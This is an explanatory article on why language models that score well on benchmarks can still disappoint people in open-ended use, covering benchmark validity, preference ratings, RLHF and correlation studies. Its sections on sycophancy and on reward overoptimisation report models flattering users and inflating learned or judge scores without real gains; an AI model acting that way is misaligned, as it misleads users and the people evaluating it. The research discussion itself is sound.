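# Whether a model that does well on benchmarks can still be poorly aligned with human preferences in open-ended use

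## What benchmarks measure and what human preference means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Benchmarks cover school mathematics, programming, medical licensing questions, factual recall and much else, and companies usually publish a table of scores when they release a model. But much everyday use is open-ended. People make requests for their own purposes, such as a cover letter, a holiday plan, or advice on a quarrel with a friend, and these requests have no single correct answer.

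A model can do well on benchmarks and still be poorly aligned with human preferences in open-ended use, meaning that people dislike its answers, reject its work or regret following its advice. The size of the gap depends on what the benchmark measures and which kind of preference it is compared with. On first reading, someone may pick an answer that an expert would reject, or that they would no longer stand by a week later.

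### How a benchmark scores a model

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In one of its examples, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is "exact match" with the known answer. If a problem is to find the cost of twelve loaves at three dollars each, a model gets the point for ending on 36, however muddled or patronising its explanation, and gets nothing for a clear explanation that ends on 35.

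Most benchmarks score answers by exact matching. Bean and colleagues found it in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and 40.7% used no other method. Only 13.0% used human ratings, and fewer than a tenth set complete real-world tasks. The typical benchmark in the review therefore did not record whether people liked an answer or could use it. The review covers papers from six academic conferences up to 2024, so it misses newer tests and those that companies publish themselves.

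Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. It can fail for mundane reasons. The AIME, a mathematics competition that some benchmarks reuse, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score would therefore not predict how well a model handles large numbers. The problem is worse for a quality such as harmlessness, which has no agreed definition to test against. About half of the reviewed papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

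Contamination and benchmark overfitting can also inflate a score. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which lets the model reproduce answers from that data. Benchmark overfitting is a gain on a test that does not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. It can result from contamination or from a developer repeatedly adjusting a model to suit a particular test. A model free of both may still disappoint people, because even an accurate score on word problems, for example, does not measure how well the model writes a condolence letter.

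### How evaluators measure preference

The usual way to measure human preference is pairwise comparison, in which an evaluator shows a judge two answers to the same prompt and records which one the judge prefers. For example, someone who needs a wedding toast can read two and pick the one they prefer without anyone first having to define a good toast.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare pairs of models from a set of 28. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models. After at least three rounds, the participant picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four qualities. Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, also has users vote between two anonymous models.

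To turn many such choices into a ranking, statisticians commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor a strength, here *a* and *b*, and sets

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance of winning a vote, a lead of 1 gives the stronger side about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. A computer finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes. Petrova and colleagues used an extended version of this model that allows for ties and for differences between groups of voters.

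Preferences differed considerably between groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55, so a single ranking of "human preference" averages over people who disagree. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall but only 13th on HELM, a collection of standard benchmarks. That comparison is loose, since a rank depends on which other models are on the list, but it shows how different the two orderings can be. Participants also found models much harder to compare on trust, ethics and safety, where they declared a tie in 65% of comparisons, than on the overall winner, where they did so in 10%. A short chat on a topic the participant chooses may give little chance to judge whether a model is trustworthy.

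Human judges are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) did much to establish this practice. It reported that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Either kind of judge may work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an answer. A rubric for the wedding toast might include whether the speech names both partners, lasts under two minutes and avoids mentioning former spouses. Rubrics make grading more consistent, but a toast can meet every criterion and still disappoint the guests.

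### Three ways a high scorer can fail people

A model that scores well on benchmarks may still give answers that users like less than a rival's. This concerns immediate preference, meaning which answer a person picks on first reading. A model that solves olympiad problems might answer a question about insomnia with a stiff page of bullet points, and most readers might choose the warmer reply beside it. The later evidence on this failure comes from public votes and from studies that compare benchmark scores with people's choices across many models.

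A different failure occurs when the work falls below the standard of those who must accept it. A program can pass every automatic test, yet the project's maintainer may reject it because it duplicates existing code or ignores the project's conventions. A pleasing manner does little to help here. The maintainer is looking partly for taste and judgement. Taste is the ability to recognise or produce better work when no mechanical check can settle which work is better. Judgement is the ability to choose well what to do next before the outcome is known, such as which bug to chase or when to abandon an approach. Expert review, user trials and attempts to measure taste and judgement are all relevant to this failure. Audits for benchmark overfitting address the earlier question of whether the high score reflected the ability at all.

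The most awkward case is an answer that people like at first but would not like on reflection. A person's considered preference is what they would endorse after checking the answer, using it or living with its effects. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses a similar notion, "reflective endorsement", which is the degree to which a person looking back from a chosen later date still supports what happened. The choice of date matters because people's preferences keep changing.

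What people prefer right after a conversation can differ sharply from what they prefer once they know the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop in a simulated store with a chatbot's help. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the chatbot to learn which products met it. The researchers had trained one chatbot on feedback given right after the conversation and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome, with a language model standing in for people in both cases. At first the shoppers rated the two almost alike, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed at 3.71. The regret rate, based on buyers' decisions to return the item, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. The experiment is good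 evidence that immediate approval can mislead. But it used small models in an artificial shop, so it is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

There is a little evidence from ordinary use as well. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated chatbot conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 conversations with both ratings, and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned from one of them that the policy was no longer in force. The result is only suggestive, because the study had eight participants and most of the conversations were about homework.

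One source of such reversals is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, and that participants rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than the baseline. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o for sycophancy, although OpenAI's *Expanding on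 what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's tests and a trial with users had generally looked good.

### Training on ratings and on checked tasks

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to be useful. One way to adjust it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the version that became standard. Contractors wrote sample answers, and the model learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which of any two answers they would prefer, using the same formula that turns votes into rankings. Finally, the first model answered new prompts, and the training procedure made answers with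 a high predicted rating more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

The other main method uses tasks that a program can check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verification function replaces the reward model and the model being trained earns a reward only when its answer is verifiably correct. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the usual cases, in which the program compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs code against a set of tests. Such checks are inexpensive to run, consistent, and harder to exploit than a reward model trained on human preferences. But open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) acknowledges, so developers use learned reward models for it. Companies combine these signals. OpenAI said that its own include whether answers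 are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, and that their relative weights shape how the model behaves. Checked tasks closely resemble the exact-match benchmarks described above, so a developer who relies heavily on them may well raise benchmark scores faster than the quality users notice in a letter or a piece of advice.

### Two early results

Benchmark scores and human preferences had already diverged in the first years of this kind of training. Those models were far weaker than today's, and later sections cover newer evidence.

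Raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model that Ouyang and colleagues trained on human preferences, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. Yet the training on preferences lowered scores on two reading-comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and on French-to-English translation. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by mixing ordinary text prediction into the last stage of training, though the model still scored below GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. But on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as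 often as GPT-3.

Another comparison in the same paper is closer to the case of a model suited to benchmarks but not to people. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Part of the reason was that only about 18% of customers' requests were for classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, while about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. InstructGPT also had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same service as the test prompts, though from different customers. The raters were about 40 contractors who stood in for the customers. They were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

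A year later, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) described models that people rated highly even though their benchmark scores had hardly changed. The researchers trained small open models on large numbers of ChatGPT's answers, a cheap method that many developers then believed could match ChatGPT. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On some benchmarks, however, the models did worse than before the training. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 17 to 10 and one with 13 billion fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

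The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 classed 57% of the base model's answers as authoritative in tone, and 98% after the most imitation training. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitator gave an overview, a list and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely inaccurate. Raters without the expertise or time to check could easily miss that. GPT-4, used as a judge, showed the same trends as the crowd workers, so agreement between an LLM judge and human raters may sometimes mean that both have made the same mistake. Scores on Natural Questions did rise, to 22 and 27, when the researchers trained on about 6,000 questions and answers made to resemble that benchmark, rather than on the data that had won over the raters.

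## Why a high score and human preference can come apart

Raters liked the models that imitated ChatGPT even though the models had not gained factual knowledge, because the ratings and the benchmark scores depended on different qualities of an answer. Such gaps can be expected for several reasons. A test may omit most of what people want, a model trained to raise a score can learn to exploit the score's mistakes, and developers may put their effort into whatever they can measure. These causes can operate together, but they have different effects, so evidence can help to tell them apart.

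### What the tests leave out

A benchmark can have good construct validity for a narrow claim, such as skill at word problems, but poor validity for a broad one, such as general quality, because word problems are not a representative sample of what people ask. Someone choosing a chatbot still tends to take the score as a sign of how good the model is overall.

Much of what people ask chatbots for has no standard test. In *Societal Impacts Research Requires Benchmarks for Creative Composition Tasks*, Shen and Guestrin (2025) analysed two million prompts that people sent to chatbots in 2023 and 2024. After filtering the prompts, they grouped them by topic and read samples from the 43 topics with the most creative language. They were looking for creative composition, meaning requests for something new that must fit given constraints, such as a cover letter, a business proposal or an email asking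 for a raise. Such requests were widespread, but most tests of creative ability concerned fiction, often at a professional standard, and hardly any covered job applications, business ideas or academic writing.

Shen and Guestrin cite four earlier analyses that put the share of creative composition between 28% and 62%. They did not estimate the share themselves, partly because heavy users distort raw counts. For example, one person's fan-fiction prompts outnumbered all the prompts that mentioned résumés.

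In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) looked for benchmarks that test common uses of language models. From a survey of Danish workers and Anthropic's data about four million Claude prompts, they identified six uses: technical help, reviewing work, generating text and ideas, finding information, summarising, and structuring data. The benchmarks that leading developers reported covered technical help, finding information and summarising. A wider search found two suitable tests of generating text and ideas, but no widely used test of reviewing work or structuring data. Reviewing work was relevant to 59% of the usage they examined, though one task could count towards several uses.

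Even when a benchmark exists for a particular use, it may test that use poorly. For summarising, Miller and Tang favoured MRCR, which tests whether a model can retrieve particular items planted in a long synthetic text. MRCR does not test whether the model can decide what to leave out, which a good summary also requires. Their search for benchmarks dates from mid-2025, so it misses newer ones.

The best recent data on what people use chatbots for come from OpenAI, which has a language model classify a million ChatGPT messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, made up 28.1% of messages in September 2026, and writing 21.4%. Help with programming, mathematics and data analysis, the subjects of many of the best-known benchmarks, had fallen to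 4.6%, from 13.5% in July 2024. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that about one in five messages were requests for information, and tests of factual recall cover some of these.

These figures exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they probably understate business and technical use, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), code and technical work made up a larger share, about a sixth of conversations with Claude. That figure also excludes Anthropic's dedicated coding tool. Written work, such as documents and presentations, made up about a third of the conversations, and explanations, guidance and similar replies another third. The case that benchmarks miss what people want is therefore strong for everyday chat but weaker for professional programming.

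A simple example shows how an omission can reverse a ranking. Suppose a benchmark scores only correctness, while the value of an answer to the user depends half on correctness and half on communication, meaning how clear and tactful the answer is. Model A gets 90 for correctness and 50 for communication. Model B gets 80 and 75. Model A wins the benchmark by ten points, but its value to the user is

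0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70,

while the value of model B is

0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 75 = 77.5.

The benchmark measures correctness perfectly and is a poor guide here only because the user also cares about something else. Someone who gave correctness more than about 71% of the weight, as a person checking a proof might, would be right to choose A.

If benchmark scores and human preferences differ because benchmarks leave out some uses, the gap should be largest in those uses, and removing contaminated questions will not close it. Shen and Guestrin cite an early Arena result that fits this explanation, in which a version of GPT-4 won 96.7% of its comparisons on Python programming but only 53.5% on film recommendations. Part of the difference may be that users can more easily tell whether code works than whether a film suggestion is good.

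### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How much harm this does depends on whether people use the measure only to choose among finished models or also to train them.

Suppose a buyer picks the top scorer from a list, and each score equals the model's true quality plus random error. The top model is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky, so its quality will on average be lower than its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, are independent of each other, and the error averages zero, then

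expected quality = average + (score − average) × *Q* / (*Q* + *E*),

where *Q* is the variance of true quality among the models and *E* is the variance of the error. With an average of 70, a standard deviation of 10 for quality and one of 5 for error, the fraction is 100/125, or 0.8. A model that scores 90 then has an expected quality of 86. The buyer should expect a small disappointment, but the top scorer is still the best bet. Random error of this kind cannot make quality fall, on average, as the score rises.

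Training a model to score well on a measure makes it more likely to produce whatever raises the score, including answers that the measure rates higher than people would. Gao and colleagues studied this in the reward models used in RLHF. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to predict its labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked its scores from both. Both scores rose at first, but later the larger reward model's score peaked and fell while the smaller one's continued to rise. The researchers call this overoptimisation.

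For reinforcement learning, they found that the true gain closely followed

*R* = *d* (*α* − *β* log *d*).

Here *d* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *α* reflects how fast quality improves at first, and *β* how fast the reward model's errors undo the gain. For example, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, quality peaks at a distance of about 2.7, with a gain of about 1.4. By a distance of 7.4 the gain is gone, and beyond that the model is worse than when it started.

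Answer length shows how this can happen. If longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data, it may learn to reward length itself. Training then produces longer and longer answers, until they no longer resemble the ones the reward model learned from and readers would prefer something shorter. The researchers found a similar rise and fall when they did no training and picked the highest-scoring of many answers. Heavy selection can therefore do the same damage as training, and this can also happen when a company tries many versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes the best.

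Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem. Fresh human ratings also help, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that each further round of retraining helps less. The 2022 experiment used small models. It also had no human raters, so it could not capture another problem that Gao and colleagues mention, which is that raters may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. A reward model that perfectly predicted those immediate choices could still lead training away from what raters would prefer on reflection.

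Later studies have found the pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that much the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the original set-up with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in for people, and asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory the best achievable gain grows roughly as

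√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of pairwise comparisons and *K* is the distance the model may move, equal to *d*² in the earlier formula. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. More data raise the limit, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M* and so raises the limit by only about 41%. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted the formula well, though a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the evidence for sharply diminishing returns is firmer than the evidence for the exact curve. The experiments chose among existing answers rather than retraining a model, and they too used no human raters.

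A model's score can rise without any improvement in quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose training reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero. Many of its answers had grown to the maximum length. Editing a prompt can have a similar effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case in which a prompt revision added vocabulary that an LLM judge favoured. The pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

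Wahi also explains why an imperfect measure is not always harmful. A judge that gives every answer five points too many still ranks them correctly, so optimising against it is safe. Errors are dangerous when they favour some answers over others and training or selection can find those answers.

Goodhart's law predicts that when a developer trains a model on tasks like those in a benchmark, the model's score and its usefulness may rise together at first and then diverge. The clearest evidence would be scores that keep rising across successive versions of the model while newly collected human ratings level off or fall. A leaderboard that lists only one version of each model cannot show this pattern.

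### How measurement shifts effort

Developers also have to decide what to work on. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* describes how measurement can distort that decision. In the simplest version of their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure the results of only one. If the tasks compete for the worker's time and the employer pays a bonus for the measured one, the worker spends less time on the other. Holmström and Milgrom gave the example of teachers, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on pupils' test scores.

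The bonus rate that serves the employer best is

*b* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how steeply the cost of effort rises within each task, and *C*₁₂ describes how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. The worker's dislike of risk is *r*, and *σ*² is the noise in the measurement. Noise and dislike of risk both reduce the best bonus. In the top line, *C*₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete, so the more the unmeasured task matters, the smaller the bonus for the measured one should be. It may be best to pay no bonus at all, even if the measurement is accurate.

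The same logic applies to a team building a language model. Suppose the team has 100 units of effort to divide between correctness and communication, and the level of each quality is ten times the square root of the effort put into it. Returns therefore diminish. Users care about the two equally, but the team's rewards may depend more on one than the other. The table shows the split that earns the team the most.

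| Weight on correctness in the team's rewards | Effort on correctness | Correctness | Communication | Value to users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| 70% | 84 | 92 | 39 | 66 |
| 90% | 99 | 99 | 11 | 55 |

As the weight on correctness increases, the model's score on a correctness benchmark rises from 71 to 99, while its value to users falls from 71 to 55. The team has not cheated, and the test may be uncontaminated.

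Benchmark scores act as an incentive when they bring a company publicity and customers, or bring its researchers credit. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter describes benchmarks similarly influencing what researchers work on. Reiter works on AI for patients, where models often produce upsetting or inappropriate text, and welcomed the greater emotional sensitivity of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. But Reiter had failed to get support for building benchmarks that measure emotional sensitivity. Without them, people treated it as less important, which further reduced interest in building them. Reiter also saw researchers choose HumanEval, a simple programming test, over the more realistic SWE-bench because SWE-bench was complex and expensive to run.

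This is one researcher's account, and outsiders can seldom see how a company divides its staff and computing power. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar explanation for GPT-5.2's weak writing. The multitask model also fits AI companies imperfectly, because their users can leave and the companies can track who returns and which answers get a thumbs-down. Companies therefore have a reason to improve qualities that benchmarks omit, though mainly those that affect immediate preference. If incentives are an important cause, the hardest qualities to measure should lag furthest behind, and a credible new test of a neglected quality should lead developers to improve it.

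### When general ability lifts everything

These arguments matter less if models are rarely strong on one quality and weak on another. A model that can follow a difficult proof may also be better at following a complicated request, noticing what a reader does not know, and keeping a long letter consistent. On this view, a more able model is better in most respects, and a benchmark can be a useful measure of ability even if few people ask its questions.

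The multitask model allows for this possibility. If work on one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative, and a bonus for the measured task increases effort on both. Gao and colleagues also found some support for the optimistic view. Their larger language model started with a higher true score and did not overoptimise more than the smaller one, though they compared only two sizes.

Greater general ability can close the gap between benchmark scores and human preference only if the higher score reflects that ability, rather than contamination or practice on one kind of question. The training that raises the score must also leave the model's other qualities intact. InstructGPT's "alignment tax" shows that training can damage other qualities, but also that developers can often repair the damage. Finally, people must be able to recognise the better answer. The raters who liked the ChatGPT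 imitators often could not, and in such cases greater ability may make people prefer a model's answers after careful thought without changing which answer they pick at first.

Most importantly, differences in general ability must be large compared with differences in particular skills. Suppose correctness and communication vary equally among models, and each is the sum of general ability and a separate skill. If general ability accounts for 90% of the variation in each, a model that leads by ten points on correctness will lead by nine on communication, on average, and pairs like A and B will be rare. If it accounts for only 20%, the expected lead is two points, and such pairs will be much more common.

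That percentage depends on which models are compared. The difference in general ability between a small model from several years ago and the best current one is likely to outweigh almost everything else. The leading models of a given month are much closer in ability, so tone, length and each company's training choices account for more of the difference between them. A benchmark may therefore predict preferences well across the whole field but poorly among the few models a buyer is seriously considering.

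## Whether scores predict preferences across models

To test whether benchmarks predict preferences, researchers collect benchmark scores and human ratings for the same models and calculate how closely they agree, usually with a correlation coefficient. The coefficient is 1 when the two rise together perfectly, 0 when there is no overall trend, and −1 when one falls steadily as the other rises. Pearson's *r* uses the values themselves, while Spearman's *ρ* uses only the order of the models.

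Someone choosing between two models needs to know something simpler, which is how often the one with the higher score is also the one people prefer. If scores and ratings both follow a normal distribution and are linearly related, the share of pairs in which they agree is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π.

When benchmark scores and human preferences have a correlation of 0.2, they agree on the order of 56% of model pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.5 gives 67% agreement. A correlation of 0.8, which most researchers would call strong, gives 80%, so the scores still put one pair in five in the wrong order.

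### A study that found close agreement

The best evidence that benchmark scores track human preferences comes from *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, by Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025). They tested four chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters) on 160 benchmarks. They also paid 2,104 people to compare the models' answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale. At least three people rated each of 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. The requests were ordinary ones, such as how to make minestrone or how to put "I need you to stop parking in my space" in a friendlier way.

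In every broad area of use, average benchmark scores correlated strongly with average ratings. Some of the best predictors were benchmarks that looked nothing like the requests, including HellaSwag, Natural Questions and several parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. One would expect this if greater general ability improves performance on most tasks at once.

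But models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings on safety and on prompts meant to provoke dishonest or harmful answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to provoke, or that the available safety benchmarks may be poor. Ratings for open question answering and language assistance, the category that included the parking request, were uncorrelated with most benchmarks.

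The researchers also tried to predict people's ratings from benchmark scores. They fitted a linear formula to three of the models, used it to predict the ratings of the fourth, and repeated this with each model left out. Most predictions were close, but they warned that four models were too few to show whether the method would work elsewhere.

### What four models can show

The four models differed mainly in size, which is partly why Schaeffer and colleagues chose the Llama 2 family. But larger models generally know more and write better, so almost any two measures that improve with size will correlate. The electricity needed to run each model would probably have correlated with the ratings too, even though it doesn't measure helpfulness.

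The study therefore shows that making a model larger tends to raise both its scores and its ratings. This can help a buyer choose between sizes of one model, but not predict which of two similarly large models from different companies people will prefer. The prediction test has the same weakness, because a formula that captured only the effect of size might also have predicted the fourth model well.

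With only four models, a benchmark can also match human ratings by chance. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so an irrelevant test has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them exactly as people do. With four normally distributed measurements of two unrelated quantities, Pearson's correlation is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it exceeds 0.8 one time in ten. The researchers calculated 8,800 correlations, one for each combination of 160 benchmarks and 55 categories of human rating. Chance cannot explain why most were strongly positive, though model size can. Chance could still account for many of the differences between individual benchmarks, and perhaps for some of the exceptions.

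The study also found that three independent patterns are needed to reproduce its table of 8,800 correlations, a result that follows from arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues identified the patterns using singular value decomposition and interpreted them as a dominant factor of general ability and subtler ones connected with safety, context and specialised knowledge.

A study of four models can never find more than three such patterns. Calculating a correlation begins with subtracting the average from each score, so that scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80 become −15, −5, 5 and 15. The results always add up to zero, and any three of them determine the fourth. Each benchmark is therefore a point in a space of three dimensions, however many benchmarks there are, and so is each category of rating. In matrix form the table of correlations is

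*C* = *AB*ᵀ,

where *A* has a row of four standardised scores for each benchmark and *B* has one for each category of rating. Because every row adds up to zero, neither matrix can have a rank above three, and nor can *C*. Random numbers would have given three non-zero singular values as well. The relative sizes of the three do contain information, but a dominant first pattern is also what four models of different sizes would produce.

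### Models from different developers

A better test uses models that differ in more than size. In *Auto-Arena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared several benchmarks with Arena's ratings, which come from users' votes. They picked nine models from Arena's top 30, each the best or latest of its family on that list. The models are now old, but few studies compare so many well-known benchmarks.

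| Benchmark | What it contains | How it is graded | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---:|
| OpenLLM Leaderboard | Average of six standard tests | Fixed answers | −0.15 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Fixed answers | 0.37 |
| MMLU | Questions on 57 subjects | Fixed answers | 0.56 |
| AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | General instructions | LLM judge | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-part questions | LLM judge | 0.83 |
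| Arena-Hard | Difficult requests from Arena users | LLM judge | 0.86 |

Scores on the tests with fixed answers matched voters' preferences much less closely than scores on the tests that set open-ended requests and had a language model grade the answers. Part of that advantage arises because Arena-Hard takes its requests from Arena itself. LLM judges may also share voters' weaknesses. GPT-4, like voters, overrated the models that imitated ChatGPT's style.

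The individual correlations are imprecise. With only nine models, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.2 to 0.9. The correlation for the OpenLLM Leaderboard was probably calculated from even fewer models, because that leaderboard covers open models and three of the nine were proprietary. The difference between the two kinds of test is more believable than the ranking of tests within each kind.

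Other researchers have reported a much higher correlation between MMLU and users' preferences. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis that put it above 0.8. Both results could be right for the models they covered. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, an analysis of more than 40 benchmarks, found that overlooked choices of method can significantly change how well two benchmarks appear to agree, and that researchers have no standard procedure for making those choices. A correlation between MMLU and human preference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models were included.

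*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found little correlation between coding benchmarks and programmers' preferences, even though code can be tested by running it. The study used an extension that suggested code inside programmers' own editors. It offered two completions from different models and recorded which one, if either, the programmer accepted. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The resulting ranking had correlations of between −0.15 and 0.10 with three established coding benchmarks, and of 0.62 with votes in Arena's coding category.

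Differences in the tasks explain some of this. Programmers mostly wanted the model to fill a gap in existing code, whereas the benchmarks consist of self-contained problems like those in a job interview or programming contest. In early trials, chat models did badly at filling gaps, usually because they misformatted the code or repeated lines that were already there, and much less often because their logic was wrong. When the researchers changed the instructions and automatically trimmed the repeated code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on a gap-filling test rose from 56% to 73%, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 7% to 49%. Changes to the surrounding software can therefore make an assistant much more useful without changing the model or its published scores.

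These correlations are based on at most ten models, so "close to zero" is again a rough estimate. *BigCodeArena* (2025), which collected votes from people who could run the code, found a similar but less extreme pattern. Its ranking correlated at 0.43 with BigCodeBench, one of the three benchmarks Chi and colleagues used, and at 0.68 with Arena's coding votes.

### When the test suits the use

Some benchmarks do predict preferences among models from different developers. Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025), in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, had people compare anonymous answers from 12 models to 57 open-ended questions in Estonian. They compared the results with the models' scores on seven benchmarks built from Estonian sources. The correlation was 0.86 for national school exams and 0.80 for a test of word meanings, but only 0.48 for correcting grammar and 0.44 for summarising news.

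This result is surprising because a summary is closer to open-ended use than a multiple-choice exam is. Lillepalu and Alumäe suspected that the scoring method was at fault. The summarising test measured how far a model's wording overlapped with a summary written by a person, and a good summary can use quite different words. More realistic tasks may therefore do little to improve a benchmark if good answers can still score poorly.

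How well scores predict preferences can depend heavily on the language of the test. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), average scores on Basque tests had a rank correlation above 0.80 with people's votes on answers in Basque, while Spanish tests showed no correlation on average. Some English and Spanish tests had large negative correlations, because models that had improved in Basque had become worse in the other languages. Many models still handle Basque badly, so basic competence probably accounts for much of the difference between good and bad answers, and a test of competence therefore predicts preferences well. Basic competence in English is less likely to separate today's leading models.

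In the speech study by Li and colleagues, the tests suited the use poorly. The 484 participants spoke a request, read replies from two of six systems and voted for one. None of the study's 20 benchmarks predicted the 7,500 votes well. The highest Kendall's *τ*, another measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.33, which corresponds to ordering ten of the 15 possible pairs of systems correctly. All the usable benchmarks together explained about 30% of the variation in votes.

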